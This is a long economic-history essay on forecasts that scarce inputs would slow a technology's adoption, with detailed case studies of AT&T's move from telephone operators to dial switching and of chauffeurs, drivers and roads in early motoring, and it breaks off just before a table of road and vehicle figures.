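# How Bottleneck Arguments for Slow Technology Adoption Have Fared, and What They Imply for AI

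## What is a bottleneck argument, and how can one be judged afterwards?

A bottleneck argument is a forecast that a new technology will spread slowly, or stop at some level, because something it needs is scarce. The scarce thing may be trained people, workers of any kind, roads and cables, or firms that have reorganised enough to use the technology. Economists call such an input a complement. It makes the technology more useful, and without it the technology works badly or not at all. Rosenberg (1969), in *The Direction of Technological Change*, gives the example of a good amplifier wasted on a poor loudspeaker.

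People have made bottleneck arguments about telephones, cars, aircraft and computers. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) quotes a 1930 warning that the telephone network would soon need most of the young women in American cities as operators. Arguments about AI often take the same form. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, and Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* examines their case.

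A bottleneck argument has three steps: the technology needs an input X, X grows slowly, and so use of the technology will grow slowly. Anyone can check the second step against the figures available at the time, and it is usually right. Most errors come from the first step, which assumes that every later version of the technology will need X because the current one does.

### The ceiling formula

Many of these forecasts come down to one division:

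Q = S / a

Here S is the supply of the scarce input, a is the amount each unit of use needs, and Q is the most use the supply can support. A forecast made this way is a ceiling forecast. Q grows at roughly the growth rate of S minus that of a, so if a is constant, use can grow no faster in the long run than the supply does.

In a hypothetical city, attendants operate every lift. Covering the day takes two attendants per lift, so a = 2. The city can recruit 6,000 attendants, which gives a ceiling of 6,000 / 2 = 3,000 lifts. Landlords already want 9,000. If the pool of recruits grows by 2 per cent a year, so does the ceiling, and it will take about 55 years to reach 9,000.

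The ceiling can be raised or removed in three ways. Engineers can lower a. If simpler controls let one attendant mind two lifts at once, a falls to 1 and the ceiling rises to 6,000 lifts. Landlords can raise S by paying more or hiring people they used to turn away. With 12,000 recruits and the old two per lift, the ceiling is again 6,000. Each of these changes multiplies the ceiling by some factor, so a city that grows fast enough will reach it again. The third way is for passengers to press the buttons themselves. The number of paid attendants per lift then falls to zero, and the formula gives no ceiling. Each passenger still does a few seconds of work, but the supply of people to do it grows in step with use.

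It does not abolish every ceiling, though. Suppose one mechanic can look after 20 lifts and the city has 250 mechanics. The attendants no longer matter, and the city stops at 5,000 lifts anyway. With several scarce inputs, and with D for the amount people would use if nothing were scarce, the formula becomes:

Q = min(D, S₁/a₁, S₂/a₂, …)

Only the smallest term counts. A forecaster can be right about the attendants and wrong about the lifts because the mechanics run out sooner, or because nobody wanted that many lifts. (Some mathematical models of AI and growth contain a softer version of the same minimum.)

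### Does the input per unit stay fixed?

Labour economists have long used a close relative of this formula. Rearranged as S = aQ, it gives the number of workers an economy will need in each occupation if every industry goes on employing people in the same proportions. From the early 1950s, several rich countries made occupational forecasts of this general kind. The American forecasts of 1963 covered 162 occupations in 124 industries up to 1975. *Projecting the Occupational Structure of Employment in OECD Countries* (Hughes, 1993) describes how planners hoped to use such forecasts to match the output of schools and colleges to employers' needs. But detailed forecasts proved too inaccurate for this, and people's education predicted their occupations less well than planners had assumed. By the end of the 1980s, Canada's forecasters still held the coefficient *a* constant, while the American,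 French, German and British forecasters projected a trend in it and then adjusted the result.

The objection from economic theory is that employers use less of an input when its price rises. Freeman (1979), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Fixed Coefficient "Manpower Requirements" Model, 1960-1970*, calls the neglect of this response the model's main flaw. He adds that forecasters who compared such requirements with crude extrapolations of supply had often predicted shortages where surpluses followed. Yet when he tested the model on 254 American occupations over the 1960s, it explained much of the change in employment, though with sizeable errors. Changes in employment varied three times as much between occupations as changes in pay did, so employers had only a mild incentive to economise on any one kind of worker. A constant coefficient a is a decent approximation when no input is very scarce,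 but a bottleneck argument applies it when one is.

Rosenberg explains why scarcity also attracts inventors. Firms always want to cut costs, so that motive alone cannot explain why engineers work on one problem rather than another. Firms start from the process they have and try to relieve its most restrictive constraint. In nineteenth-century England that was often workers who might strike. When boiler-makers struck at William Fairbairn's works in Manchester, he set out to do without them, and in 1837 he patented a riveting machine. By his account, two men and a boy could then fix as many rivets in an hour as three men and a boy had fixed in a twelve-hour day. That would be 3 worker-hours instead of 48, a sixteenfold fall in a. Fairbairn had an interest in promoting both the machine and himself, so the exact ratio deserves some doubt.

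Rosenberg's cases are mostly successes, and he concedes that historical examples prove nothing by themselves. He also thinks shortages were less effective at prompting invention in farming, where the people who felt them seldom had the training to invent a way around them. Still, inventors can learn from a published bottleneck argument where a solution would be profitable, so some of these forecasts fail partly because people believed them.

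### Four kinds of limit

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, list the need for new skills, supporting infrastructure and business reorganisation among the things that slow a technology's spread. A simple shortage of workers is a fourth. It helps to distinguish these bottlenecks because they have different remedies.

A labour limit is a shortage of workers. It eases when higher pay draws people from other work or when a machine takes over the task. A skill limit arises when workers are available but cannot yet do the job. Training time sets a minimum delay unless someone redesigns the tool to require less skill. An infrastructure limit is a lack of things like roads, airfields or power lines. Money and construction crews can remove it, but often only after a public body has decided to pay.

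An integration bottleneck is a delay caused by the need to redesign work, equipment, rules or organisations around a technology. Feigenbaum and Gross compare the automatic clothes washer, which took over one task that hardly affected any other, with barcode scanners. Scanners also looked like a simple replacement for a shop worker's labour, but to get the full benefit shops needed computer systems, stock-control software, trained staff, suppliers willing to print the codes and customers who accepted them. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, reports the economic historian Paul David's finding that the mechanical reaper spread later in Britain than in the United States partly because British fields were small and divided by hedgerows, an obstacle that training more reaper drivers would not have removed.

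The ceiling formula is hard to apply to integration, because there is no stock of "reorganisation" to put in the numerator. Integration arguments usually predict a delay and leave the final level of use open, which makes them harder to refute. A forecast that reorganisation will take a long time can go unrefuted for decades, whereas a forecast of at most 3,000 lifts is refuted as soon as the 3,001st is installed.

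A technology usually escapes any of these limits through complementary innovation, meaning a new device, practice or institution that reduces the technology's need for a scarce input or supplies more of it. Examples are Fairbairn's riveter (a device), passengers pressing their own lift buttons (a practice) and driving schools (an institution).

### How technologies spread without any bottleneck

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among the people and firms that could use it. Plotted against time, the share of users typically follows an S-shape, slow at first, then fast, then flat. The classic study is Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, which fitted such curves to the take-up of a new kind of seed in different parts of the United States. The curve he used, the logistic, has the form

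Y = K / (1 + e^−(b + ct))

where Y is the share of use at time t, K is the ceiling, c is the speed of the climb and b fixes its starting date. Griliches traced differences in the ceiling and the speed, at least in part, to how much farmers in each area gained by switching. His ceiling therefore comes from demand. A ceiling forecast is a claim that supply will stop a technology before demand does, and a bottleneck argument without a number is a claim about c.

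So slow diffusion alone is not evidence of a bottleneck. The clothes washer took more than 40 years to spread from a quarter of American homes to three quarters, even though households did not have to reorganise to use it. The video recorder took less than 10 years. Hall suggests that hand-operated washing machines may have been good enough to make automatic ones less urgent.

The adoption lag is the time between a technology's first practical use and its wide use. Published averages measure a slightly different lag, from a technology's invention to its arrival in a given country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimates an average of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Fink and his co-authors find an average of 41 years for 31 technologies, including 51 for the telephone, 39 for cars, 28 for passenger aviation and 14 for personal computers. Both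 studies find that newer technologies arrive faster. Part of that trend may result from when the data end. Mobile 4G appeared in 2009, so data ending in 2023 cannot show any country waiting 40 years for it.

The best-known long lags involve general-purpose technologies, which have uses across the economy, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and steam is another.

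### The verdict scale

A bottleneck forecast can turn out in four ways. The imaginary city, with its forecast limit of 3,000 lifts, can illustrate all of them.

| Verdict | What happened | In the city of lifts |
|---|---|---|
| Removed | Use passed the forecast limit and no other shortage stopped it | Passengers press the buttons, mechanics are plentiful, and landlords install all 9,000 lifts |
| Moved | Use passed the forecast limit, and then another scarce input took its place | Passengers press the buttons, but 250 mechanics can look after only 5,000 lifts |
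| Held | Use stayed at or below the limit, because of the shortage | The city has 3,000 lifts and landlords are still waiting |
| Never binding | The shortage did not arrive, because demand was lower or the input more plentiful than the forecaster supposed | Landlords wanted only 2,000 lifts |

To tell a shortage that was never binding from one that was removed, we need evidence that it once caused problems, such as pay rising faster than in similar jobs, vacancies that employers could not fill, or customers on waiting lists. A surplus years later does not distinguish the two, because the warning could have been wrong or could have led people to fix the shortage.

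The cotton industry of eighteenth-century England is the textbook case of a limit that moved from one stage of production to another. John Kay's flying shuttle sped up weaving until spinners could not keep pace. New spinning machines then produced more yarn than weavers could handle, until Edmund Cartwright's power loom removed that limit. Body armour is a case where the limit remained. As firearms improved, armour that could stop a bullet became too heavy to wear. Rosenberg mentions a suit of 1588 that weighed over 100 pounds without its leg pieces, and by the mid-1600s infantrymen commonly wore a leather jerkin.

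The verdict also depends on what the forecaster ruled out. According to Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024), steam engines never became light enough for wide use on farms, where heavy machines damage the soil, but tractors with internal combustion engines did. A forecast that steam would not plough most fields would therefore have been right, while a forecast that no engine would do so would have been wrong. Each forecast should be judged on its own wording, because otherwise a critic can always find some later invention to refute it with.

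The other thing to record is how many years passed between the forecast and the removal of the limit. The count should stop when use passes the forecast ceiling or, if the forecaster gave no figure, when the remedy has come into ordinary use. Stopping at the invention would make removal look far too quick. A Kansas City undertaker invented a mechanical telephone switch in 1889, but AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919.

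### Sound forecasts that failed, and limits that fell without much happening

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. It burned so much fuel that it paid only where fuel was cheap, above all at coal mines. Someone who predicted that steam engines would stay there would have understood the machine correctly and looked right for half a century. Then James Watt's separate condenser cut the fuel needed for each unit of work. The limit moved from fuel to metalworking, because Watt could not find anyone to bore a cylinder accurately enough. His engine became commercially viable only once John Wilkinson's boring mill could do it.

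A ceiling forecast is a conditional claim that use cannot exceed Q if each unit of use keeps needing the same amount of the input (a) and supply keeps growing at the assumed rate. The claim may be true and the prediction still false, because one of those conditions changed. A failed prediction therefore doesn't show that the forecaster's arithmetic was bad, but it is fair to ask whether there were already signs that a could fall, such as a prototype or a rival firm that had managed with less.

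Whether a bottleneck argument was right also depends on the time period. A mill owner in 1720 who ignored steam and built a water wheel made the right choice, even though the limit on steam was later overcome. If a limit lasts fifty years, the argument was right for anyone planning ten years ahead.

Some changes still came slowly after the engine improved. Steamships and locomotives appeared about a century after Newcomen, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two centuries after him. For a time the railways increased the number of horses, because people needed them to haul goods between the station and the farm.

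Hall gives several reasons why such a gap is normal. Adopters must pay for training and equipment as well as the technology itself, and these investments take time to produce returns. They can't recover most of that money, so a cautious buyer gains by waiting to see how the technology develops. The old technology may also improve in response to competition, as sailing ships did in the nineteenth century. And a remedy may be worth its cost only in some places. AT&T's automatic switches made economic sense in large exchanges long before they did in small ones, and dials replaced its last operators in 1978, on an island off California.

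## Did the telephone run out of operators?

Before dialling, operators connected telephone calls by hand. The caller lifted the receiver, a light came on at a switchboard in the local exchange, and an operator plugged her headset into the caller's line and asked for the number. If she could reach the other line, she joined the two with a cord. In a big city she usually couldn't, because a typical exchange held no more than 10,000 lines, so she passed the call to a second operator at the other line's exchange. Sometimes a third operator had to link the two exchanges. Feigenbaum and Gross, in their account of how AT&T replaced this system, cite peak rates of 200 to 300 calls an hour for the operators who answered callers and 800 to 1,000 for those who completed the connection.

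Besides plugging in cords, operators timed calls, wrote the billing tickets and helped callers who had the wrong number. Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, adds that in the early decades they also took messages, made wake-up calls and summoned doctors. AT&T wanted young, white, American-born women for the job, preferably high-school graduates living with their families, with good eyesight, legible handwriting and a pleasing voice. It hired no Black operators until after 1940. The supply of operators (S in the ceiling formula) was therefore partly AT&T's own choice.

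### Does the work grow with the square of the subscribers?

A network with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs of callers, so doubling the subscribers roughly quadruples the pairs. A town with 1,000 subscribers has 499,500 pairs, and a city with 45,000 has about 1.01 billion.

Most of those billion pairs never call each other, though, so the number of pairs affects the payroll indirectly. As a city adds exchanges, more calls cross from one to another and need two or three operators each. Operators also have more exchange names to learn and more switchboard positions to reach, so they take longer to train and make more mistakes. Feigenbaum and Gross simplify this by treating the cost of manual switching as proportional to the square of the number of subscribers.

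The national census figures they reproduce look much milder. Between 1902 and 1917, when operators still connected nearly all calls, the number of telephones in the United States rose fivefold, yet the industry's employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. Those averages mix New York with villages, so they may hide a steep rise in the largest cities, but they do rule out a square law for the country as a whole. A cautious forecaster in 1917 would have assumed that a, the labour each call needed, was roughly constant nationally and rising in the big cities.

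### Thirty years with a machine that wasn't good enough

The mechanical switch, which connected calls without an operator, was invented before operators ran short. Almon Strowger, an undertaker, invented it in 1889, and the company he founded had it working at La Porte, Indiana, by November 1892. The caller turned a dial, each turn sent electrical pulses down the line, and the pulses moved selectors at the exchange until they reached the right number. Price reports that Strowger offered the technology to the Bell System, the group of local companies that AT&T came to own, and got no reply.

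The buyers were independent companies, mostly in small towns and rural areas where there were too few calls to pay for an operator at night. AT&T began experimenting with its own machines in 1902. Its early automatic exchanges neither saved much money nor improved the service, and by 1905 its manual system was fast and dependable in exchanges of almost any size. Its managers also doubted that callers could work complicated equipment without a skilled operator supervising. It took another decade of tests for the machines to match operators' speed and accuracy.

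In 1917 Bancroft Gherardi, an AT&T engineer, sent the chief engineer a memorandum comparing manual and machine switching on speed, accuracy, cost, customer sentiment and the shortage of qualified operators, which AT&T called the "labor problem". AT&T began advising its local companies to install machines in large cities with several exchanges and to keep operators elsewhere. The engineers expected the change to cut the number of operators needed by 70 to 80 per cent.

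A 1937 internal company history gives three reasons for the decision. Operators' wages had risen sharply, the company had trouble finding and keeping enough of them, and manual service had become very complex.

### How close was the limit?

W. M. Orbach wrote the warning about young women in May 1930, in a memorandum for an assistant to AT&T's president. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2022), an earlier draft of the same research, quotes it more fully. Orbach argued that demand for operators had grown faster than the population, and that competition from other employers for the same women, above all since the First World War, had pushed up wages and then telephone rates. He warned that if the present growth continued, the company would need most of these women within "a few years".

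*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), a study of how dialling affected women's work, provides census figures that let us check this. In 1930, about 108,000 (3.6 per cent) of the 2.97 million working white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 were operators at telephone companies. The number of operators had grown fastest between 1910 and 1920, at about 6 per cent a year. At that pace, operators would have taken more than 40 years to make up half of the group.

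The number of operators employed at any one time understates how many women companies had to hire, because up to 40 per cent of operators left every year. A company might have to hire 400 women over a decade to keep 100 switchboard positions filled. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about one in seven white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point. Getting from one in seven to one in two at the same pace would have taken about 20 years, and longer if the population grew. So Orbach was right about the direction but off by a couple of decades on the date, unless AT&T's hiring standards shrank the pool of eligible women far more than these figures allow for.

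AT&T's own records describe recruiting trouble between 1910 and 1920, and Price thinks the jump in wages during and after the war was probably the main thing that changed managers' minds. Evidence from individual cities is less supportive of a shortage. Feigenbaum and Gross studied 2,992 cities and found that those where more young women already had jobs, a rough sign of a tight labour market, did not convert to dial sooner. However, the share of young women's jobs that were operator jobs rose quickly before a city converted. AT&T seems to have created its own shortage through its growth and narrow hiring rules. The shortage led to higher pay and worse service well before the supply of women ran out.

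### Everything attached to the switchboard

Having a good machine and a reason to buy it was not enough, because AT&T had built its whole business around the operator. Feigenbaum and Gross call switching an "integral task", meaning a task that interacts with all the others in the firm. They put the point in a small model. Suppose a telephone company carries out several activities, such as billing and repairs, and each one combines its own task with switching. The cost of an activity is

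g = 1 − (α/2)(s + t) − β·[s = t]

Here s is 1 if a machine does the switching and 0 if an operator does, and t is defined the same way for the activity's own task. Each task the firm automates saves α/2. The bracket equals 1 when the two tasks use the same kind of technology and 0 otherwise, so β is the benefit of matching them.

If α = 0.2 and β = 0.15, the activity costs 0.85 when every task is manual, 0.90 when only switching is automated, and 0.65 when everything is automated. A company that replaces only its operators is therefore worse off, even if the switches are free. This happens whenever β is larger than α/2. Automating everything avoids the problem, but the company must then pay to change every task, which is only worthwhile once the machines are good enough.

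The model assumes that halfway measures can fail, so the evidence for this has to come from AT&T's history. AT&T had to make many changes to introduce dial service. Telephone numbers in big cities consisted of an exchange name and four digits, and callers couldn't dial a name on a dial that had only digits. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three characters of the exchange name and then the four digits. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt that dial service would have been possible without this. AT&T also had to make and distribute new telephones, print new directories, and design equipment that let dial and manual exchanges call each other during the conversion. Some exchanges needed new buildings, and every exchange needed temporary operators for jobs that would soon disappear.

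Callers had to learn to do the operator's work. AT&T taught them through newspapers, radio, film previews and in-person demonstrations. Some refused to dial. The New York Telephone Company laid a special line to J. P. Morgan's office so that he could keep talking to an operator. In 1930, the United States Senate passed a resolution demanding that the dial telephones in its offices be replaced with the old ones.

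Dialling also replaced operators' wages with a capital cost, and state regulators had to approve any change in prices, which often went up. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, although engineers took only a few minutes to cut the wires to the old board and connect the new equipment.

Changes in the workforce fit this account. In cities of up to 100,000 people, conversion left telephone companies with more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers and fewer electricians. The number of operators also fell, but by less than Gherardi's engineers had expected for the big cities. Feigenbaum and Gross describe the drop as nearly 50 per cent, though their estimate of −0.443 in natural logarithms equals a drop of about 36 per cent. Operators still handled long-distance, information and emergency calls.

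The shortage of operators was a bottleneck that pushed AT&T to adopt mechanical switching, but a second bottleneck, the difficulty of integrating it, slowed adoption. Factory owners had the same difficulty with electric motors.

### Why small exchanges waited longest

AT&T introduced its first dial telephones in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. The share of Bell telephones with dials reached 32 per cent by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940. The last manual exchange closed in 1978 on Santa Catalina Island, which had only about 2,000 people.

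The long tail follows from the arithmetic of connections. Let c be the cost of serving one possible connection by hand, c′ the cost by machine, Q the number of subscribers and F the cost of converting the exchange. If costs follow the square, conversion pays when

(c − c′)Q²/2 > F

An exchange with a tenth of the subscribers saves a hundredth as much. If engineers double the saving per connection, the smallest exchange worth converting shrinks by only about 30 per cent, because Q must exceed the square root of 2F/(c − c′). The formula overstates the effect of size, since a small exchange needs less equipment (a smaller F) and the labour probably grew more slowly than the square of the number of subscribers. But adoption did follow the predicted pattern. By 1940, 98 per cent of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some dial service, compared with 79 per cent of cities ranked 51st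 to 100th, 31 per cent of those ranked 101st to 500th, and 7 per cent of the rest. More than two in five Americans still lived in rural areas at the time.

This looks like the reverse of the early years, when country towns had dials and big cities didn't. An independent company in a small town wanted calls covered at night, and the early switches could handle a few hundred lines. AT&T wanted relief from the complexity of large cities, and it took decades to build a machine that could handle them.

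Other delays had little to do with size. The Depression slowed new installations, and wartime limits on copper almost stopped them. Local managers made the decisions, and some moved slowly. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, didn't get it until 1939.

Monopoly may not explain the slow switch to automatic exchanges. AT&T faced little competition and regulators capped its profits, but Feigenbaum and Gross think regulation gave it a reason to automate. Regulators set prices to give a return on capital, so a company that bought more equipment could ask for higher prices. The switch took about as long in Britain and Australia, where the state ran the telephones. Both countries opened their first automatic exchange in 1912, and Britain closed its last manual one in 1976 and Australia in 1991.

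### What happened to the operators

Telephone operators remained numerous for decades after automation began. Telephone companies employed about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930. The number fell to 153,000 in 1940, after a decade of depression and conversions to automatic switching. Price uses a different count, which rises from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 around 1950, then falls below 250,000 by 1960 and to 40,000 by 1984. On his figures, the job peaked some 30 years after AT&T began to automate it. This was partly because demand for calls kept growing, and partly because hotels, hospitals and large firms hired operators for their own switchboards, over 41,000 of them by 1940.

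The effect on the labour needed per call is easier to see in the industry's totals, which cover all women employed by telephone companies. Most of these women were operators.

| Year | Telephones (millions) | Calls (billions) | Women employed | Women per million calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 11.7 | 21.8 | 171,000 | 7.8 |
| 1922 | 14.3 | 24.6 | 208,000 | 8.4 |
| 1927 | 18.5 | 31.6 | 243,000 | 7.7 |
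| 1932 | 17.4 | 30.0 | 205,000 | 6.8 |
| 1937 | 19.5 | 33.6 | 203,000 | 6.1 |

Between 1922 and 1937 calls rose by 36 per cent while the number of women operators fell slightly. Labour per call, which was still rising when AT&T began converting to automatic switching, fell by more than a quarter.

The 2024 paper estimates the effect on young women by comparing cities that converted at different times. It covers 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 converted by 1940. After conversion, the number of young operators dropped by 50 to 80 per cent and stayed down. The estimated change in the share of young women with jobs is 0.03 of a percentage point, with a margin of error of about 0.8 of a point either way. The lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 of a point, so this estimate alone is too imprecise to establish that other work made up for the loss. The growth of other jobs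 is better evidence. A larger share of young working women became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed any before, and a larger share went into restaurant work. These are presumably some of the employers Orbach complained about. In the cities where the Depression hit hardest, though, conversion did reduce young women's employment.

Women who were already operators fared worse. Feigenbaum and Gross tracked them through family trees on a genealogy website, since most of the women changed their surnames when they married. Ten years later, women who had been operators in cities that converted were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in cities that had not. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job, and those who kept working more often ended up in lower-paid occupations.

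In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the decline in operators might be nearly over, because she thought no machine in the foreseeable future could handle the mix of credit-card, directory, conference and payphone calls they still dealt with. The Bell System installed its first permanent electronic switching system the next year, and within 20 years the number of operator jobs had fallen by more than four fifths from its 1960 level.

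### Who forecast the telephone well?

Ithiel de Sola Pool, a political scientist at MIT, reviewed predictions made about the telephone between 1876 and the Second World War. In *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) he concluded that the best forecasters, such as Alexander Graham Bell and his early backers, understood the technology and also had to think about who would pay for it. The best-known failure came from William Orton, who knew the communications business as president of the Western Union telegraph company. Late in 1876 he turned down an offer to buy all of Bell's telephone patents for $100,000, which American Heritage's *Hindsight, Foresight, and No Sight* (2026) calls the worst decision in American business history.

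Pool's finding fits the two AT&T memoranda quite well. Gherardi weighed costs and customers' feelings as well as engineering, and his advice to convert the big cities first and leave the small ones describes what AT&T did for the next 20 years. Orbach extended one trend. But Gherardi worked for AT&T, so his forecast was partly an announcement of the company's plans. Outsiders with the same knowledge might have done less well.

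### The verdict

The operator limit counts as **removed**. AT&T struggled to recruit operators and paid sharply higher wages in the 1910s, and these problems helped persuade it to automate. That is enough to call the shortage real, at least in the large cities. The nearest alternative is "never binding", since the country was nowhere near running out of young women in 1930 and AT&T could have hired from a wider group at any time. The limit did not move to another input for long. Telephone companies needed more mechanics and engineers after conversion, but there is no sign that a shortage of them held back service, and the wartime copper shortage ended with the war.

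Neither memorandum gave a maximum number of telephones, so the duration of the limit is measured here up to when dialling came into ordinary use. Half of Bell telephones had dials by the middle or late 1930s, less than ten years after Orbach's warning. But by 1930 AT&T had been installing dials for over a decade, and a third of its telephones already had them. The limit took about 20 years to remove, counting from 1917, when Gherardi described the shortage and the company did not yet have a dial in service.

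## Did the car run out of drivers and roads?

The best-known bottleneck argument about cars is attributed to Gottlieb Daimler, the German engineer who built some of the first ones. According to Stuttgart Tourist's *Automotive Anecdotes*, Daimler thought world demand would not exceed one million motor vehicles, "if only for lack of available chauffeurs". Another version, in an anonymous list called *predictions that missed the mark*, raises the figure to four million, moves the forecast to the early twentieth century and names nobody. Neither version mentions a speech, a letter or an exact date, and no original has turned up. Daimler died on 6 March 1900, according to museum-digital's *Gottlieb Daimler (1834-1900)*, so any version dated later cannot be his. He may have said it, but an unsourced anecdote is poor evidence that anybody made the forecast, so it gets no verdict.

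Not every car needed its own chauffeur, so a, the number of chauffeurs needed per car, was always below 1, and a million chauffeurs could serve more than a million cars. Horner (2021), in *Much of the horror of motoring is centred on the chauffeur*, finds that the first British motorists, in the late 1890s, usually drove themselves and made their own repairs at the roadside. The United States had 450,000 cars and 100,000 chauffeurs by 1911, according to Atlas Obscura's *The Insolent Chauffeurs of America’s Early Automobile Era*. At that ratio, about 0.22 chauffeurs per car, a million chauffeurs would have been enough for 4.5 million cars.

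People did worry about a shortage of drivers, though, and some of them left dated records.

### Why early cars needed a mechanic on board

Early petrol cars were hard to start and easy to stall, and they shook so much that they needed frequent adjustment and repair. University of Houston's *The Chauffeur Problem*, a summary of research by the historian Kevin Borg, quotes a 1903 Cadillac advertisement that promised buyers "a round trip". Rich people who did not want to learn the mechanics hired chauffeurs who knew them.

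The obvious candidates for chauffeur were the coachmen these families already employed. Some managed the change easily. Horner describes a country doctor in Devon whose coachman, by the family's account, became a driver and mechanic in three days. But an instructor at a London motoring school complained in 1903 that coachmen over thirty would never become engineers, and the best chauffeurs generally came from bicycle shops and engineering works.

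Such men were scarce for a while. A London car maker opened a driving school partly because its customers kept hiring away its experts at higher wages, as Ann Arbor Argus-Democrat's *An Automobile School* reported. Bus companies had a harder time because they needed dozens of drivers. Commercial Motor's *The Dearth of Motorbus Drivers* (1906) attributes much of the buses' mechanical trouble to a lack of qualified men. Most recruits had worked with horses. They learned to steer, change speed and brake, passed a police test, and then took the engine apart in side streets out of curiosity. According to Commercial Motor's *The Provision of Drivers*, the steam-wagon companies of Lancashire turned away six applicants for each one they hired. Only one in four hires was fairly satisfactory, and one in twenty was really good. A company therefore had to interview about 28 people to find a fairly satisfactory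 driver and 140 to find a really good one.

The same scarcity of knowledge caused the "chauffeur problem" that Borg describes, a phrase car owners and garage managers used between about 1903 and 1912. Chauffeurs took a cut, often 10 per cent, of what their employers paid to garages. If a garage refused, a chauffeur could damage the car and blame the garage. Other chauffeurs took the car out at night and charged theatregoers for rides. Borg notes that coachmen had skimmed money too, but their employers knew horses and could see what was going on, whereas a car owner who could not tell a fouled spark plug from a broken valve had to take his chauffeur's word.

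Much of the evidence comes from employers, and Horner thinks the arrogant chauffeur was less common than wealthy writers claimed. Pay is better evidence, but the figures are patchy. Some British writers remembered £4 or £5 a week between 1900 and 1905, whereas a 1906 chauffeurs' handbook suggested 30 shillings (£1.50) or more. In 1914, a reader of *The Autocar* magazine doubted that anyone had ever paid £4. In New York, a report in Utah Digital Newspapers put chauffeurs' earnings at $40 to $50 a week when the state began to examine them, and some candidates could hardly read the questions.

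### How the owners took the wheel

*The Dearth of Motorbus Drivers* proposed that city bus companies deal with the shortage by separating driving from repair. The driver would only steer, change speed and brake. A padlocked strap would keep him out of the engine, and travelling fitters with tools on a motor tricycle would deal with breakdowns. A company could then train ordinary men as drivers, because each bus needed only a small share of a mechanic's time. The magazine also noted that designers had recently begun to simplify their vehicles for the same reason.

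The same thing happened in private motoring. Garages, which had started out storing cars as livery stables stored horses, began to sell repairs, and motoring clubs set up repair services that owners could use without going through a chauffeur. Stern (1913) wrote in *The Automobile* that German doctors and businessmen no longer feared to travel alone, because most of the car's parts worked automatically and the troublesome ones were easy to reach. *Coachmen Are Fast Becoming Chauffeurs* (Utah Digital Newspapers) reports that coachmen in New York were enrolling to become chauffeurs because modern cars no longer needed an experienced mechanic at the wheel.

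Henry Ford's Model T took this furthest. Its driver worked a two-speed gearbox with the feet, which avoided the gear-changing that troubled most drivers until General Motors patented an easier gearbox in 1929. Ford had almost 7,000 dealers by early 1913, with one in every American town of 2,000 people or more, and set fixed prices for parts and repairs. Mail-order firms also sold parts. Hugill (1982) notes in *Good Roads and the Automobile in the United States 1880-1929* that most farmers, who were used to machinery, did their own repairs. The price of the touring car fell from $850 in 1908 to $298 in 1923, which brought in buyers who could just afford a car and would not have hired a chauffeur.

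The electric starter mattered less than its reputation suggests. Drivers previously had to start the engine with a hand crank, which took strength and could break an arm. Cadillac fitted electric starters to its 1912 models, but Ford did not offer one on the Model T until 1919, by which time Americans had bought millions of hand-cranked cars. The starter made driving possible for people who could not or would not use a crank, but owners had already been driving themselves for years before it arrived.

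Nor did the law do much to stop owners from driving. As late as 1909, only twelve states and the District of Columbia required every driver to have a licence, and Flink, in *The Car Culture*, adds that in most of the states that issued licences an applicant could get one by post. The Glidden tours, a series of long-distance reliability trials from 1905 to 1913, even required owners to drive their own cars. (Most of those "owners" turned out to be car company executives.)

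In 1914, unemployed chauffeurs wrote to *The Autocar* to dispute a claim that good chauffeurs could not be found. At about the same time, American chauffeurs lost their power because of new laws, stricter garages and the spread of mechanical knowledge, which the First World War then sped up. Private cars still needed drivers, and only a driverless car would have changed that, but owners did the driving themselves, unpaid, as telephone callers took over operators' work when they began to dial.

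The limit on drivers counts as **removed**. The shortage was real, because employers poached staff and could not fill posts with competent people. There is still a case for "never binding", because the supply of cars was the tighter limit. Even in the early years, car factories could not meet demand, and one of Ford's first investors wrote in 1903 that every factory in Detroit had sold its entire output. The shortage of drivers mostly showed up as high pay, bad service and broken buses. Removal took about eight years, counting from the 1906 complaint to 1914. It may have taken longer for the buses, whose companies could not ask passengers to drive.

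### Did the roads come before the cars?

American roads around 1900 were terrible. Engineers had known since the early nineteenth century how to build macadam roads from compacted broken stone, but the technique fell out of use once the railways succeeded. Most country roads were dirt. In 1905 one writer warned motorists to expect two deep ruts with a stony ridge between them that would scrape the bottom of the car.

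Contemporary forecasts about roads are harder to document than complaints about them. Collections of failed predictions credit the magazine *Harper's Weekly* with a remark in 1902 that nobody would soon build roads specially for cars, but the remark has the same weakness as the Daimler line. *The Road to the Model T* (Wells 2007) gives better evidence of what people thought. A writer in the *Independent* magazine said in 1903 that the country's roads "put our civilization to shame", and others dismissed imported French and German cars as white elephants, too delicate for American conditions. The implied bottleneck argument is that cars would remain toys for city streets and a few good suburban roads until somebody rebuilt the rest.

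Cyclists and farmers had been demanding better roads since before there were cars to use them. The Post Office added pressure by refusing to deliver mail to farms where the roads were too poor, and farmers badly wanted the service. This pressure achieved little. Massachusetts, one of the more active states, built 47 miles of improved highway in 1896, which brought its total to 109. In 1907 it built another 47 miles, at almost $10,000 a mile, and its highway officials complained that cars were destroying the roads they already had.

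National figures show the order of events better. In this table, the vehicle counts for 1920 and 1930 are the census population divided by Hugill's figures for people per vehicle. The road mileages are rounded federal totals, and "surfaced" includes plain gravel.
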